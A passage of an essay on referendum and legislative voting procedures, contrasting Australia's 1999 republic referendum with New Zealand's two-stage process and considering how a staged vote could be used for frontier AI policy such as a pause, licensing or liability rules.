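Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, polls found majority support for a republic in principle. Delegates at a 1998 constitutional convention also backed a republic in principle, by 89 votes to 52 with 11 abstentions. They preferred a model in which parliament would choose the president to no change by 73 to 57, with 22 abstentions. Many republicans wanted a directly elected president instead. If 60 voters in 100 want a republic, but 15 of those 60 prefer the monarchy to a president chosen by politicians, the proposal loses by 55 to 45. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *1999* lists a majority against the proposal in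 every state, though by less than half a percentage point in Victoria.

New Zealand's procedure might have given Australia a republic if direct election had won the second stage and kept the support of people who wanted parliament to choose. But Australia's constitution would still have required a final vote on a specific amendment, with a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states. In that vote, supporters of whichever model lost could have joined the monarchists again. Unlike most of New Zealand's reformers, Australia's disagreed about what should replace the status quo, and no ballot design would have removed that disagreement.

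### A two-stage choice for AI policy

A legislature could adapt New Zealand's procedure to frontier AI. It would vote first on whether existing law is adequate, then on which policy should replace or supplement it, and finally on whether to enact the winning policy or keep the law as it is.

The first vote would separate legislators who think no new law is needed from those who dislike a particular bill, who now vote together. Speaker Johnson's objection to a moratorium, for example, would be a reason to reject a pause but not to vote that existing law is adequate. The question would have to describe existing law, including state laws and their uncertain future in the courts, because otherwise two legislators could both vote for change and mean different things by it.

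Ganghof identifies a serious weakness in procedures like this. In his example, legislators first decide whether the practices of large banks are harmful and then decide how to regulate them. Legislators who fear that the second vote will lead to very strict rules have an incentive to deny the harm in the first. A senator who would welcome a disclosure law but fears a pause might similarly vote that existing law is adequate. The final vote reduces this incentive because the senator could still oppose a pause then, but it does little for a senator who expects to be in the minority.

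The House of Representatives' "queen of the hill" rule is unsuitable for the second stage. Under this rule, members vote yes or no on several versions of a bill in turn, and the version with the most yes votes wins. If members vote sincerely and compare each version with current law, this ranks the versions by their support against the status quo. It would choose policy A in the 100-voter example, although most voters prefer B. Direct votes between each pair of policies would avoid that mistake, but they might reveal a majority cycle. The legislature would then need a rule for resolving the cycle, preferably one agreed before anyone knew who would benefit.

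Someone would also have to write the list of options. New Zealand could have only one electoral system at a time, but a country can combine licensing with liability, or follow a pause with licensing. A ballot that offered each of the three policies only on its own could leave out the combination that most legislators would rank first. Each option would need enough detail for people to know what they were choosing, such as how long a pause would last and whether a licensing law would override state laws.

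Even a clear winner at every stage would show only what the voters or legislators preferred at the time. Better evidence on whether tests detect dangerous models, or whether developers can pay for the harm they cause, could change the second vote without changing the first. A legislature might therefore reasonably hold the first vote now and order studies of the options before the second. New Zealand's government had promised in advance to hold a binding vote if the public wanted change. Without a similar commitment from the people who control the agenda, the status quo could stay in place for years after a vote against it.
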